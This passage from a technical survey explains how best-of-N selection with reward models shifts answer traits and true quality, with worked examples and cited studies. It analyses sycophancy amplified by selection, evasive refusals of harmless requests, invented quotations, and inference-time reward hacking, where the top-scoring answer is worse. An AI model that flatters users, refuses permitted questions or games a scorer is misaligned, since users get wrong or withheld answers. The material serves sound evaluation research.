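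Best-of-N needs no correction for where its candidates came from, since it simply returns the highest scorer. Developers need importance weights when they want a sample from a particular target distribution, such as an exponentially tilted base model. They then pick a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, which is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the setting that produced it. For the tilted target and a candidate from temperature i, the weight is proportional to

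π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / qᵢ(y)

Without the division, answers that a setting produces unusually often would have an unfair advantage. The same kind of weighting can estimate, from a mixed pool, how the base model would behave at its ordinary temperature. With long answers, the weights can differ by factors of millions, as in the 100-token example, so a few candidates may determine the result.

Shi, Trippe and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge*, used importance weights with mixed temperatures. Their method drafted continuations with a diffusion language model, which writes many tokens at once, and corrected them towards the output of a stronger conventional model. The candidates' temperatures were evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.7, and the target was the conventional model at 0.2. Adding candidates steadily improved accuracy on MATH problems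 and on MBPP, a programming benchmark, when the temperatures were mixed, but barely improved it when every candidate came from the target temperature. With the default four candidates, the gains over a single candidate were still small, at 0.6 points on MATH and 1.0 on MBPP, and accuracy on another programming benchmark fell by 1.2 points.

The comparison shows that a mixture can beat a single low temperature, where near-duplicates are most common, but it did not include a single intermediate temperature. The weights also came from model likelihoods rather than a reward model, and Shi and colleagues left out a normalising constant that differs between temperatures. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias but report that the method works well in practice. At temperatures below 1, the omission gives too much weight to candidates drawn at the lowest temperatures.

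### Mixed pools against one well-chosen temperature

The best-known results for mixed pools come from Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and social reasoning. For each question, they drew one answer at temperature 0 and 1,024 at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. They checked the answers against known solutions instead of using a reward model, so that its errors would not affect the results.

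On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% with 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6 and 73.3% with the samples from all temperatures pooled. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, the gain was 7.3 points. But the mixed pool contained about twelve times as many samples. When Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples from Qwen3-4B at a single temperature, slightly more than the mixed pool had, the advantage of mixing on AIME 2025 fell from 13.3 points to 6.67 points, which is two questions.

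The best temperature differed by question. One AIME question needed 128 samples at temperature 1.1 but 256 at temperature 0.7. Another had 2 correct solutions among 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and none at 0.9. Chance could explain some of these differences. If the true success rate at 0.9 were also 2 in 1,024, a run of 1,024 samples would contain no correct solutions about 13% of the time. The test with 13,312 samples is better evidence for a real effect, because the extra samples at one temperature solved no further questions with valid reasoning. They did produce some additional correct final answers, but the reasoning behind those answers failed GPT-5's validity check.

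Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, investigated why using a single temperature remains standard if mixing helps so much. They tested four models on three benchmarks, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On almost every question, the success rate had a single peak, either at temperature 0 or somewhere above it. They then calculated the best way to divide K samples among the temperatures. This mix beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K. Most of the advantage disappeared when they let the single temperature change with K.

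With an exact checker and one question, there is no reason to mix, because every sample should come from the temperature with the highest success rate. Mixing can pay only when questions have different best temperatures. Suppose that two questions each have a success rate P_E per draw at their own best temperature and P_C at a compromise between the two. Splitting K samples gives each question K/2 draws at P_E, while the compromise gives both questions K draws at P_C. For small success rates, splitting is better only if

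P_E > 2 · P_C

With 100 samples and P_E = 2%, splitting solves each question about 64% of the time. A compromise with P_C = 1.5% solves it 78% of the time, and one with P_C = 0.5% only 39%. (Splitting also assumes that the temperature suited to one question is useless for the other, so any overlap makes it a little better than this.)

Orly and colleagues found that questions of similar difficulty usually share enough good temperatures for a compromise to work. Difficulty varies a great deal, but the best temperature for a given K depends mainly on questions that take roughly K draws to solve, because the model solves much easier questions at almost any reasonable temperature and much harder ones at none. Adjusting one temperature to K therefore recovers most of the benefit of mixing. An even mix did slightly worse than a carefully tuned temperature but never much worse, since some of its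 samples always fell in a useful range. It is a reasonable default for developers who have an exact checker but no data for tuning. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving out temperatures from 0.1 to 0.3, because higher temperatures can also produce the answers found at these low ones.

### Mixed pools with a learned reward model

Few studies directly test mixed-temperature pools with a learned reward model. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) draws candidates from a small Gemma model at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8 and uses a reward model to choose among 2 to 32 of them. It presents the results to illustrate how the chosen answer changes, not as a benchmark. *WebUIProof* (2026) also combines low and high temperatures, but it scores web interfaces by running them and uses the winners as training data. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies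 for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) uses several temperatures per prompt to widen exploration during reinforcement learning.

CarBoN, a method by Tang and colleagues, comes closer to a direct test. It draws half of the N candidates at temperature 0.8 and scores them with a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. It then fits a new temperature and a shift that favours some tokens over others, so that the top-scoring quarter of those candidates becomes more probable. The adjusted model produces the other half of the pool, and the final choice is among all N candidates.

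The fitted temperature rose with N and with each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. This agrees with the simple model, but the procedure finds the temperature that best reproduces the high-scoring answers, not the one that gives the best accuracy. The fitted temperature is higher when those answers vary more. In a separate test of fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 on a small Llama model, lower temperatures generally gave higher accuracy, although very low ones gained little from extra candidates. Accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6, and 0.8 gave the best results overall.

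Tang and colleagues also ran the method with only the temperature adjustment, drawing half of the pool at temperature 0.8 and half at the fitted temperature. This mixed-temperature pool with a learned scorer gained almost nothing. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when the single highest-scoring of 256 candidates was the answer.

| Model | All at 0.8 | Half at the fitted temperature | Both adjustments |
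|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 50.0% | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.8% | 70.8% | 73.4% |

The Llama differences amount to two or three problems out of 500. The Qwen model improved clearly only with both the new temperature and the token shift. Under ordinary best-of-N, its accuracy stayed between 70.8% and 71.0% as the pool grew from 8 candidates to 256. With both adjustments, it reached 72.6% at 64 candidates.

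These results do not rule out a benefit from mixing a wider range of temperatures, but the gains reported for pass@K are no reason to expect one. A developer using a learned reward model has to compare temperature settings by the quality of the selected answers, at the same N that will be used in deployment. The best setting may not suit other ways of combining answers. A majority vote, for example, can discard a rare bad answer that best-of-N would return. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the best temperature range for majority voting varied from model to model.

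### Variety in the pool and variety among users' answers

Best-of-N can give users similar answers even when the pool is varied. Suppose that half of the poems a model writes for some prompt rhyme, and that the reward model scores every rhyming poem above every unrhymed one. A pool of 64 will contain about 32 of each kind, but best-of-64 will return an unrhymed poem only if all 64 are unrhymed. The probability of that is 1 in 2⁶⁴, so practically every user who enters the prompt will get a rhyming poem. Increasing N makes the pool more varied but concentrates the returned answers among those the reward model scores highest.

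Different users can receive different answers even when each user's pool contains near-duplicates. This happens, for example, if a developer gives each user one of ten different system prompts and samples at a low temperature.

When the selection rule is deterministic, as in best-of-N, two runs on the same prompt can differ only if they draw different candidates. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) makes this point about methods that choose a varied set of answers from a pool. One of the paper's methods also randomizes the selection, so the same pool can yield different sets. Developers who want different users to get varied answers therefore need to measure variety after selection, by running the whole procedure many times on the same prompt.

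### Other sources of variety

Developers can also vary the input. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, altered the image and wording of each question without changing its meaning, and took the model's most probable answer to each of eight versions. The model then chose among these answers. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 44.6%, compared with 42.8% when the eight candidates came from temperature sampling and 43.8% for a single answer with no selection. About half of the advantage over temperature sampling came from two benchmarks on which temperature sampling scored zero.

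Another method is to vary the plan before the model writes a solution. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) separates planning from solving and sets a temperature for each. With four samples per programming problem, raising the planning temperature gave the largest and most consistent increase in the number of problems solved. Varying the plan can change how the model approaches a problem without raising the temperature of the solution itself, where a high temperature can introduce a mistake at any token.

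The density formula for mixed temperatures also covers these methods, with qᵢ as the model's distribution under prompt or plan i. The same N-fold limit applies relative to the average of these distributions. The reward model should score every candidate against the user's original question, because an answer may fit a reworded prompt well and still miss what the user asked.

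## Which behaviours become more common

Best-of-N can change how long answers are, how often they flatter the user and how often they refuse, even if the reward model's developers never considered those traits. A trait becomes more common if it occurs more often among high-scoring answers than among the rest. A trait unrelated to the score keeps its base rate at every N. For example, if 30% of a model's answers use British spelling at every score level, about 30% of the answers chosen by best-of-64 will use it too.

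### Predicting a trait's rate

The averaging identity gives a trait's rate after selection from its rate at each score rank. Suppose 20% of the answers in the top tenth of scores open with a compliment to the user, and no other answers do. The winner comes from the top tenth with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ, so the rate of compliments after selection is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ). As N grows, this rate levels off at 20%, because only 20% of even the highest-scoring answers open with a compliment.

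Suppose that every answer in the top 0.1% of scores contains an invented quotation, and no other answer does. The chance that the selected answer contains one is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is tiny for small N but approaches 100% as N grows.

A trait can also become more common as N increases and then nearly disappear. Suppose that half of the answers between ranks 0.7 and 0.95 end with a reading list, and no others do. At small N, reading lists become more common because these answers beat the weaker ones below them. At N = 64, however, about 96% of winners rank above 0.95, where no answers have reading lists.

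| Trait | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment (20% of the top tenth) | 2.0% | 6.9% | 16.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Invented quotation (all of the top 0.1%) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 63% |
| Reading list (half of ranks 0.7 to 0.95) | 12.5% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, express the change as a covariance over the base model's answers:

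rate after selection − base rate = N · Cov(trait, uᴺ⁻¹)

where the trait counts as 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not, and u is the answer's score rank. For N = 2 the weight is u itself, so a trait grows if the answers that have it rank higher on average. For large N, only the highest ranks carry much weight, and the average rank can mislead. Answers with a reading list have an average rank of 0.825, yet best-of-64 almost eliminates them.

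### Why a small pilot misses rare traits

A developer who tests 20 prompts with 16 candidates each has 320 answers. In the invented-quotation example, there is a 73% chance that none of them contains an invented quotation. The developer would then measure a rate of zero, and might raise N to 1,000 without expecting the rate to reach 63%. The developer would need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one invented quotation.

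A larger pilot at N = 16 would measure the rate accurately but still give little warning, because the true rate there is only 1.6%. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove more generally that if two reward models produce the same trait rates except in the top share δ of scores, their rates after selection differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. Differences confined to the top 0.1% of scores therefore have little effect until N is in the hundreds.

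### Length, formatting and style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists several features that often raise an answer's score without improving it: extra length, bullet points, jargon, and broad statements that avoid specifics. The evidence on length is now more mixed than this suggests.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer, with padding raising the average length from 171 words to 477. A reward model with no length bias would score the two correct versions above the incorrect answer equally often. The oldest model scored the padded version above the incorrect answer more often than it did the unpadded version, but several newer models did the reverse. Developers had trained the newer models on data curated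 to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. Best-of-N with such a model could make answers shorter.

Selection usually has a moderate effect on answer length. With 64 candidates per prompt on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Fein and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.10 between length and score, ignoring its sign. If lengths and scores both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.10 shifts the average length at N = 64 by 0.10 × 2.34, or about 0.23 standard deviations. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidates each. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference.

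These correlations must be calculated from answers to the same prompt, because a figure that pools all prompts also reflects differences between questions, and these don't affect which candidate wins. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a published method for removing length bias, which cut the average pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But the pooled figure hid a new bias towards short answers. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction.

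Reward models can also give higher scores to the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model relative to a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and the reward model's score was about 0.1 on average, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. The answers came from 24 language models, so the result matters most to developers who pool candidate answers from several models.

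### Hedging, and traits that move together

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When a hedged and an unhedged answer were both wrong, all five reward models usually scored the unhedged one higher. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The tests used prepared answers rather than best-of-N runs, but they suggest that best-of-N selection makes hedging rarer even where doubt is justified.

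A trait can also become more common because it tends to accompany something the reward model favours. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that did not. A reward model biased towards brevity could therefore make flattery more common even if it had no bias towards flattery.

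Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty added to the reward. Its answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Best-of-N sampling may not have the same effect, since it only chooses among answers the model already gives. Still, the result supports their advice to track length, confidence and sycophancy together when testing a change to a reward model.

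### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran an early test of how selection affects it. They drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and selected with the reward model used to train Claude 2. As N rose to 32, the model became less likely to change its answer to fit the user's stated belief, and less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

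Both forms of sycophancy fell further when Sharma and colleagues had the same reward model score a conversation in which the user first asked for truthful answers. The original scores therefore sometimes ranked a sycophantic answer above a more truthful one, even though selection reduced sycophancy overall. Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often over the course of its reinforcement learning. That training used different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, but it shows that a result for selection may not carry over to training with the same reward model.

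Shapira and colleagues explain how results can differ from one set of prompts to another. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. When they then ran best-of-N with a different base model, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. The average over all prompts could therefore stay flat even if selection made the model more sycophantic on a third of them.

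Newer reward models still make this error. Fein and colleagues used questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but a newer one reached 58%.

Selection also inherits any sycophancy in the base model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training stages of several open models, including SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu, and concluded that most of it arises in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, with preference training playing a secondary role. A developer who selects from a model with no preference training should therefore still expect some sycophantic candidate answers.

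### Refusals and evasive answers

If a model refuses a request in one answer out of ten, and the reward model scores refusals above any other answer, best-of-16 returns a refusal 81% of the time. The developer may want this for a dangerous request, but it can also happen with a harmless question that resembles one.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, saw signs of this trade-off. They paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make several models say harmful things. One type of model generated 16 replies at each turn, ranked them with a reward model trained to recognise harmlessness, and showed the worker the two least harmful. By the workers' own ratings, these models were the hardest to attack at all three sizes tested. Ganguli and colleagues thought this was because the models tended to give evasive answers, but this was their impression from the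 conversations, and they did not report how often it happened. At the largest size, models trained with reinforcement learning scored equally well on harmlessness, and both types still produced some harmful replies.

### The limit set by the pool

Selection cannot return a behaviour that is absent from the candidate pool, and it cannot avoid one that every candidate shares. If a trait occurs in a share p of the base model's answers to a prompt, then for any reward model

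pᴺ ≤ rate after selection ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The chance that the selected answer has a given trait lies between the chance that all N candidates have it and the chance that at least one does. If 90% of the answers to a prompt are bad, even a perfect selector returns a bad one 18.5% of the time at N = 16 and about 0.1% of the time at N = 64. If all the answers are bad, increasing N doesn't help.

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues separates failures caused by the pool of answers from those caused by the reward model. They prompted Claude 1.3 to agree with users' misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers to each. For the hardest misconceptions, best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model returned a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal selector that always preferred a truthful answer would still have returned a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because none of the 4,096 answers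 corrected the user. In about 50% of cases, then, the pool contained a correction but the reward model scored a sycophantic answer higher. A better reward model could fix those cases, but the ones with no correction in the pool require a different prompt or base model.

An ordinary reward model's scores can't show that every candidate is bad, because they have no fixed zero point. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an outside option to the training comparisons, so that people can reject all the answers. An answer's score is then the log-odds that people would choose it over the outside option, and a negative score means the answer is unacceptable. If all the scores are negative, the developer can draw more candidates or return none.

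### Measuring a trait on one scored pool

A developer can estimate a trait's rate at many values of N without running best-of-N separately for each.

1. Draw M answers to each of several hundred typical prompts, using the base model and temperature planned for the product, and score them all.
2. Label each answer for the trait. A short program can count words or bullet points, but flattery needs human judges or another model.
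3. Sort the answers to each prompt by score, and plot the share with the trait at each rank, averaged over prompts.

The plot shows which traits are concentrated at the top. To get the rate at a given N, imagine choosing N of the M answers at random. The answer in position i, counting from the lowest score, wins if it is among those chosen and the other N − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the probability of this is

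C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

The trait's rate for a prompt is the sum of the winning probabilities of the answers that have it. Suppose the answers in positions 6 and 10 of a pool of ten have the trait. At N = 4 their probabilities of winning are 10/210 and 84/210, so the trait's rate is 45%, compared with 20% at N = 1. At N = 8 the answer in position 6 cannot win, because only five answers score below it, and the answer in position 10 wins 80% of the time.

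*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* gives a version of the formula for pools with repeated answers. Suppose L answers in the pool score below a given text, and E score the same or lower, including every copy of the text itself. The text then wins with probability [C(E, N) − C(L, N)] / C(M, N). If different answers tie, the same formula gives the probability that the winner comes from the tied group, and the developer can use the trait's average rate within that group.

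The estimate is least precise when N equals M, because each prompt then supplies only one winner. With 500 prompts and a true rate of 6.2%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. A pool several times larger than N reduces this error. A developer interested mainly in N = 64 can reduce labelling by labelling every answer in the top 5% of each pool and only a random sample of the rest. The top 5% contains 96% of the winners.

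Calculating the rate separately for different kinds of prompt can also reveal opposite changes that cancel out in the average. The measurement needs repeating whenever the base model changes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to a reward model can help with one base model and do harm with another, even though every score on a fixed set of test answers is identical.

The method gives no rates for N above the pool size M, and Gui, Shao and colleagues warn against extending the curve past that point. The invented quotations that fill the top 0.1% of scores have a rate of 1.6% at N = 16 and 6.2% at N = 64. A trait found in 13% of the top 1% has rates of 1.9% and 6.2%. The two would be hard to tell apart with a pool of 64, but at N = 1,000 the quotations reach 63% and the other trait only 13%.

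## Why true quality can fall as N grows

The identity that gives how common a trait becomes also gives average quality, if Q(u) now means the average true quality of the base model's answers at score rank u. As N grows, the winners' ranks move towards 1, so whether more candidates help depends on how Q(u) changes as u approaches 1.

### The winner's curse and Goodhart's law

A very high score usually comes from both a good answer and a scoring error in its favour, so choosing the highest score selects for both. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder, who wins, has usually overestimated its value.

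The winner's curse alone does not make answers worse. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is 1 point above it in quality, with error accounting for the other point, and an answer that scores 4 points above the mean is 2 points above it in quality. The reward model overstates how good both answers are, but the higher scorer is still better on average, so more candidates keep helping. Overoptimisation occurs only if average quality falls as scores rise somewhere near the top.

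Many papers on the subject cite Goodhart's law, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law doesn't specify how much selection a measure can withstand, but we can judge that from the shape of Q(u).

### Quality by score rank

We can plot the average true quality of answers against their score rank, with the lowest-scored answers on the left and the highest on the right. A perfect reward model gives a curve that never falls, and a useless one gives a flat line. An ordinary reward model gives a curve that rises over most of its length but may fall among the highest-scored answers.

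If average quality never falls as rank rises, adding candidates never lowers the average quality of the chosen answer. An extra candidate changes the result only when it outranks the current winner, and higher-ranked answers are on average at least as good.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if the curve rises and then falls, quality under best-of-N has a single peak in N. An extra candidate brings a gain from the rising part of the curve and a loss from the falling part. Increasing N by one multiplies the weight on each rank u by u. Because the rising part lies at lower ranks, the gain shrinks proportionally more than the loss, so once the loss outweighs the gain, it does so for every larger N.

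Suppose that 40% of the answers in the lower half of the ranks are correct, 70% of those between ranks 0.5 and 0.98, and 30% of those in the top 2%.

| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers returned | 54% | 61% | 65% | 59% | 41% | 30% |

Accuracy peaks at N = 5. By N = 64 it is well below that of a single unselected answer, and as N grows further it settles at 30%, the accuracy among the highest-scoring answers.

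Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that any bounded measure of quality has at most one turning point as N grows. This cannot be true in general, because if the top 0.01% of answers in the example were correct 90% of the time, accuracy would rise to 65%, fall to about 32%, and then climb towards 90% once N reached the tens of thousands. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove the weaker statement that quality changes direction no more often as N grows than the curve does as rank increases. They add that averaging over prompts can create extra turning points, for example when quality peaks at low ranks on easy prompts and at high ranks on hard ones.

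### Why a fault near the top stays hidden

In the earlier formula for the effect of an extra candidate, the weight uᴺ(1 − u) is the probability that the current winner ranks below u and the new candidate ranks above it. The current winner is unlikely to rank below u unless u is close to 1, and the new candidate cannot rank above u when u is 1. The weight therefore peaks near rank 1 − 1/N, so the curve's slope there matters most.

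By the same rule, the N at which accuracy peaks suggests where the curve turns down. If accuracy peaks at N = 3, the turn is probably near the 75th percentile of scores, and if it peaks at N = 68, the turn is probably near the 98.5th.

A fault confined to the top fraction d of scores therefore has little effect until N is around 1/d. The chosen answer comes from that fraction about 10% of the time when N is 0.1/d, and almost always when N is 10/d. For the invented quotations, which filled the top 0.1% of scores, those values of N are 100 and 10,000.

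### How the tail of the errors decides the outcome

Gui, Shao and colleagues assume that the score is true quality plus an independent error and that quality has a maximum. They find that what happens at the top of the curve then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

The simplest case has only correct answers, with quality 1, and incorrect ones, with quality 0. A correct answer with a score of 10 must have an error of 9, and an incorrect one must have an error of 10. If p is the probability density of the errors, then

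odds that an answer scoring s is correct = odds for the base model · p(s − 1)/p(s)

If an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9, the answer is almost certainly correct, but if the two are about equally rare, the score is almost no evidence either way. The table shows the chance that an answer is correct under three kinds of error, all with a scale of 1, when half of the base model's answers are correct. The tails of the Laplace distribution shrink by a constant factor with every extra point. Student's t distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, looks like a normal curve but produces extreme values far more often.

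| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, and this ratio keeps growing for larger errors. Quality under best-of-N therefore keeps improving towards its maximum. With Laplace errors, an error one point larger is always 2.7 times rarer, so quality reaches a plateau between the base model's average and the maximum. With Student's t errors, or any others with heavy tails, the ratio approaches 1 as errors grow. The very highest scores then carry no information about quality, so quality under best-of-N falls back to the base model's average as N grows. In the Student's t example, quality is highest at N = 11.

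When the scorer's errors are normally distributed, quality improves slowly as N grows because very high scores are rare. If answers are simply right or wrong, the failure rate falls more slowly than any power of N, whereas with an exact checker it falls exponentially.

A more accurate reward model delays the decline under heavy-tailed errors but does not prevent it. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated selection with N up to 512 and errors drawn from a Student's t distribution with 2.5 degrees of freedom. When the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, quality peaked at N = 12 and then fell by 0.50 standard deviations. When it was 0.95, quality peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.30 standard deviations. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the tails are close to normal, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theory implies that it eventually falls.

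Even rare heavy-tailed errors eventually cause the decline as N grows. Suppose one answer in 10,000 receives a heavy-tailed error and the rest receive normal ones. At N = 64, the rare errors can change accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points, because a pool of that size seldom contains one. When N is large enough, nearly all the selected answers have a heavy-tailed error.

Kwa and colleagues had reached a similar result for answers whose score exceeds a high threshold, which resembles best-of-N with a large N. They set no upper limit on quality. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, and very high quality is much rarer than very large errors, average quality returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, as with normally distributed errors, average quality grows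 without limit. Their paper developed from a forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which concludes that optimising calls for restraint when errors are heavy-tailed but not when they are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in real scores. They had an open reward model, Starling 7B, score 16,000 short texts generated by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, although the test did not measure them separately. If the errors were also independent of quality, quality should have kept rising as N grew, but Gao and colleagues had found that it fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on quality, though they note that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails.

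### When errors depend on quality

A bad answer's score is often harder to predict than a good answer's, because a bad answer can be obviously bad or convincingly bad. In the egg example, the two acceptable answers scored 0.4 and 1.6, and the three poor ones scored −1.1, −0.3 and 1.9. The poor answers scored lower on average, but the highest score went to one of them, the confident paragraph that recommended ten minutes.

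Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that best-of-N can end up worse than choosing an answer at random, even when the errors are normal. This happens when the spread of the errors depends on quality and is largest at a quality level that is worse than average. As N grows, the highest scores eventually all come from that level.

Suppose that half of the base model's answers are correct. Correct answers' scores have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect ones' have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Among answers that score above 2, 64% are correct. Above 4, only 26% are, and above 6, only 1%. The accuracy of best-of-N follows the same course:

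| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers returned | 50% | 61% | 65% | 50% | 21% |

The spread outweighs the average at high scores because, with normal distributions, the difference in spread changes the log-odds at a score s in proportion to s², while the difference in averages changes them only in proportion to s.

Simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues showed the same reversal on a continuous scale of quality. When the errors varied most for bad answers and the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, quality peaked at N = 4. By N = 512 it had fallen by 1.94 standard deviations, to below the average of unselected answers. When the errors varied most for good answers, quality was still rising at N = 512.

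Errors can do harm even when they are not largest for the worst answers. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, quality has no upper limit, and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality, but they are so large that the highest scores come almost entirely from this middle group. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected answers cannot settle more than one standard deviation above the original average, even though the model occasionally produces much better answers and the reward model scores those without error.

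### The best correct answer against the best incorrect one

For tasks with right and wrong answers, best-of-N succeeds only when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses selection as a contest between these two. If a share p of the base model's answers is correct, a pool of N contains about pN correct candidates and (1 − p)N incorrect ones. As N grows, the best score in each group moves further into that group's upper tail.

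As N starts to increase, accuracy rises if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half of the time. At very large N, the chosen answer almost always comes from whichever group, correct or incorrect, has the heavier upper tail of scores. When both groups' scores are normally distributed, their means determine whether accuracy rises or falls at first, and their standard deviations determine whether it is high or low at very large N, so there are four possible patterns.

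| Higher average score | Larger spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins at every N. Khalaf and colleagues list the same four patterns and call the second "reward grokking". The third, overoptimisation, is the hardest to anticipate because tests at small N show steady improvement.

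Yano and colleagues estimate where the third pattern turns. The highest of n normal draws is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. With averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and incorrect answers, the two best scores are about equal when

μ_c + σ_c·√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the averages differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A small error in measuring the standard deviations can therefore change the estimate of n* more than tenfold.

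Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order scale, not the exact optimum, although it agreed well with the best N in their simulations. Exact calculation shows that it doesn't always agree so well. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, accuracy peaks at N = 5, close to the estimate of 7. If the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.3 instead, n* is about 260, but accuracy peaks at 71% around N = 15 and drops to 64% by N = 260. The formula estimates when the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one, and accuracy can start falling well before that. It also leaves out how many of the base model's answers are correct, and √(2 ln n) overstates the highest score at practical pool sizes.

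Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. They report averages and variances for six reward models on three combinations of benchmark and base model. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Both differences were present in 71% of individual problems, which therefore met the conditions for the third pattern.

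Accuracy does not necessarily fall at practical values of N on that 71% of problems. In one of the 18 cases, the variances were 19 and 20 and the averages differed by 4.4, which puts n* far beyond any feasible N. A large variance can also come from unusually low scores, which don't affect which answer is chosen. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the incorrect answers' scores stretched further below their average than above it for all six reward models. The formula for n* assumes symmetrical normal curves, so it overstates the danger there.

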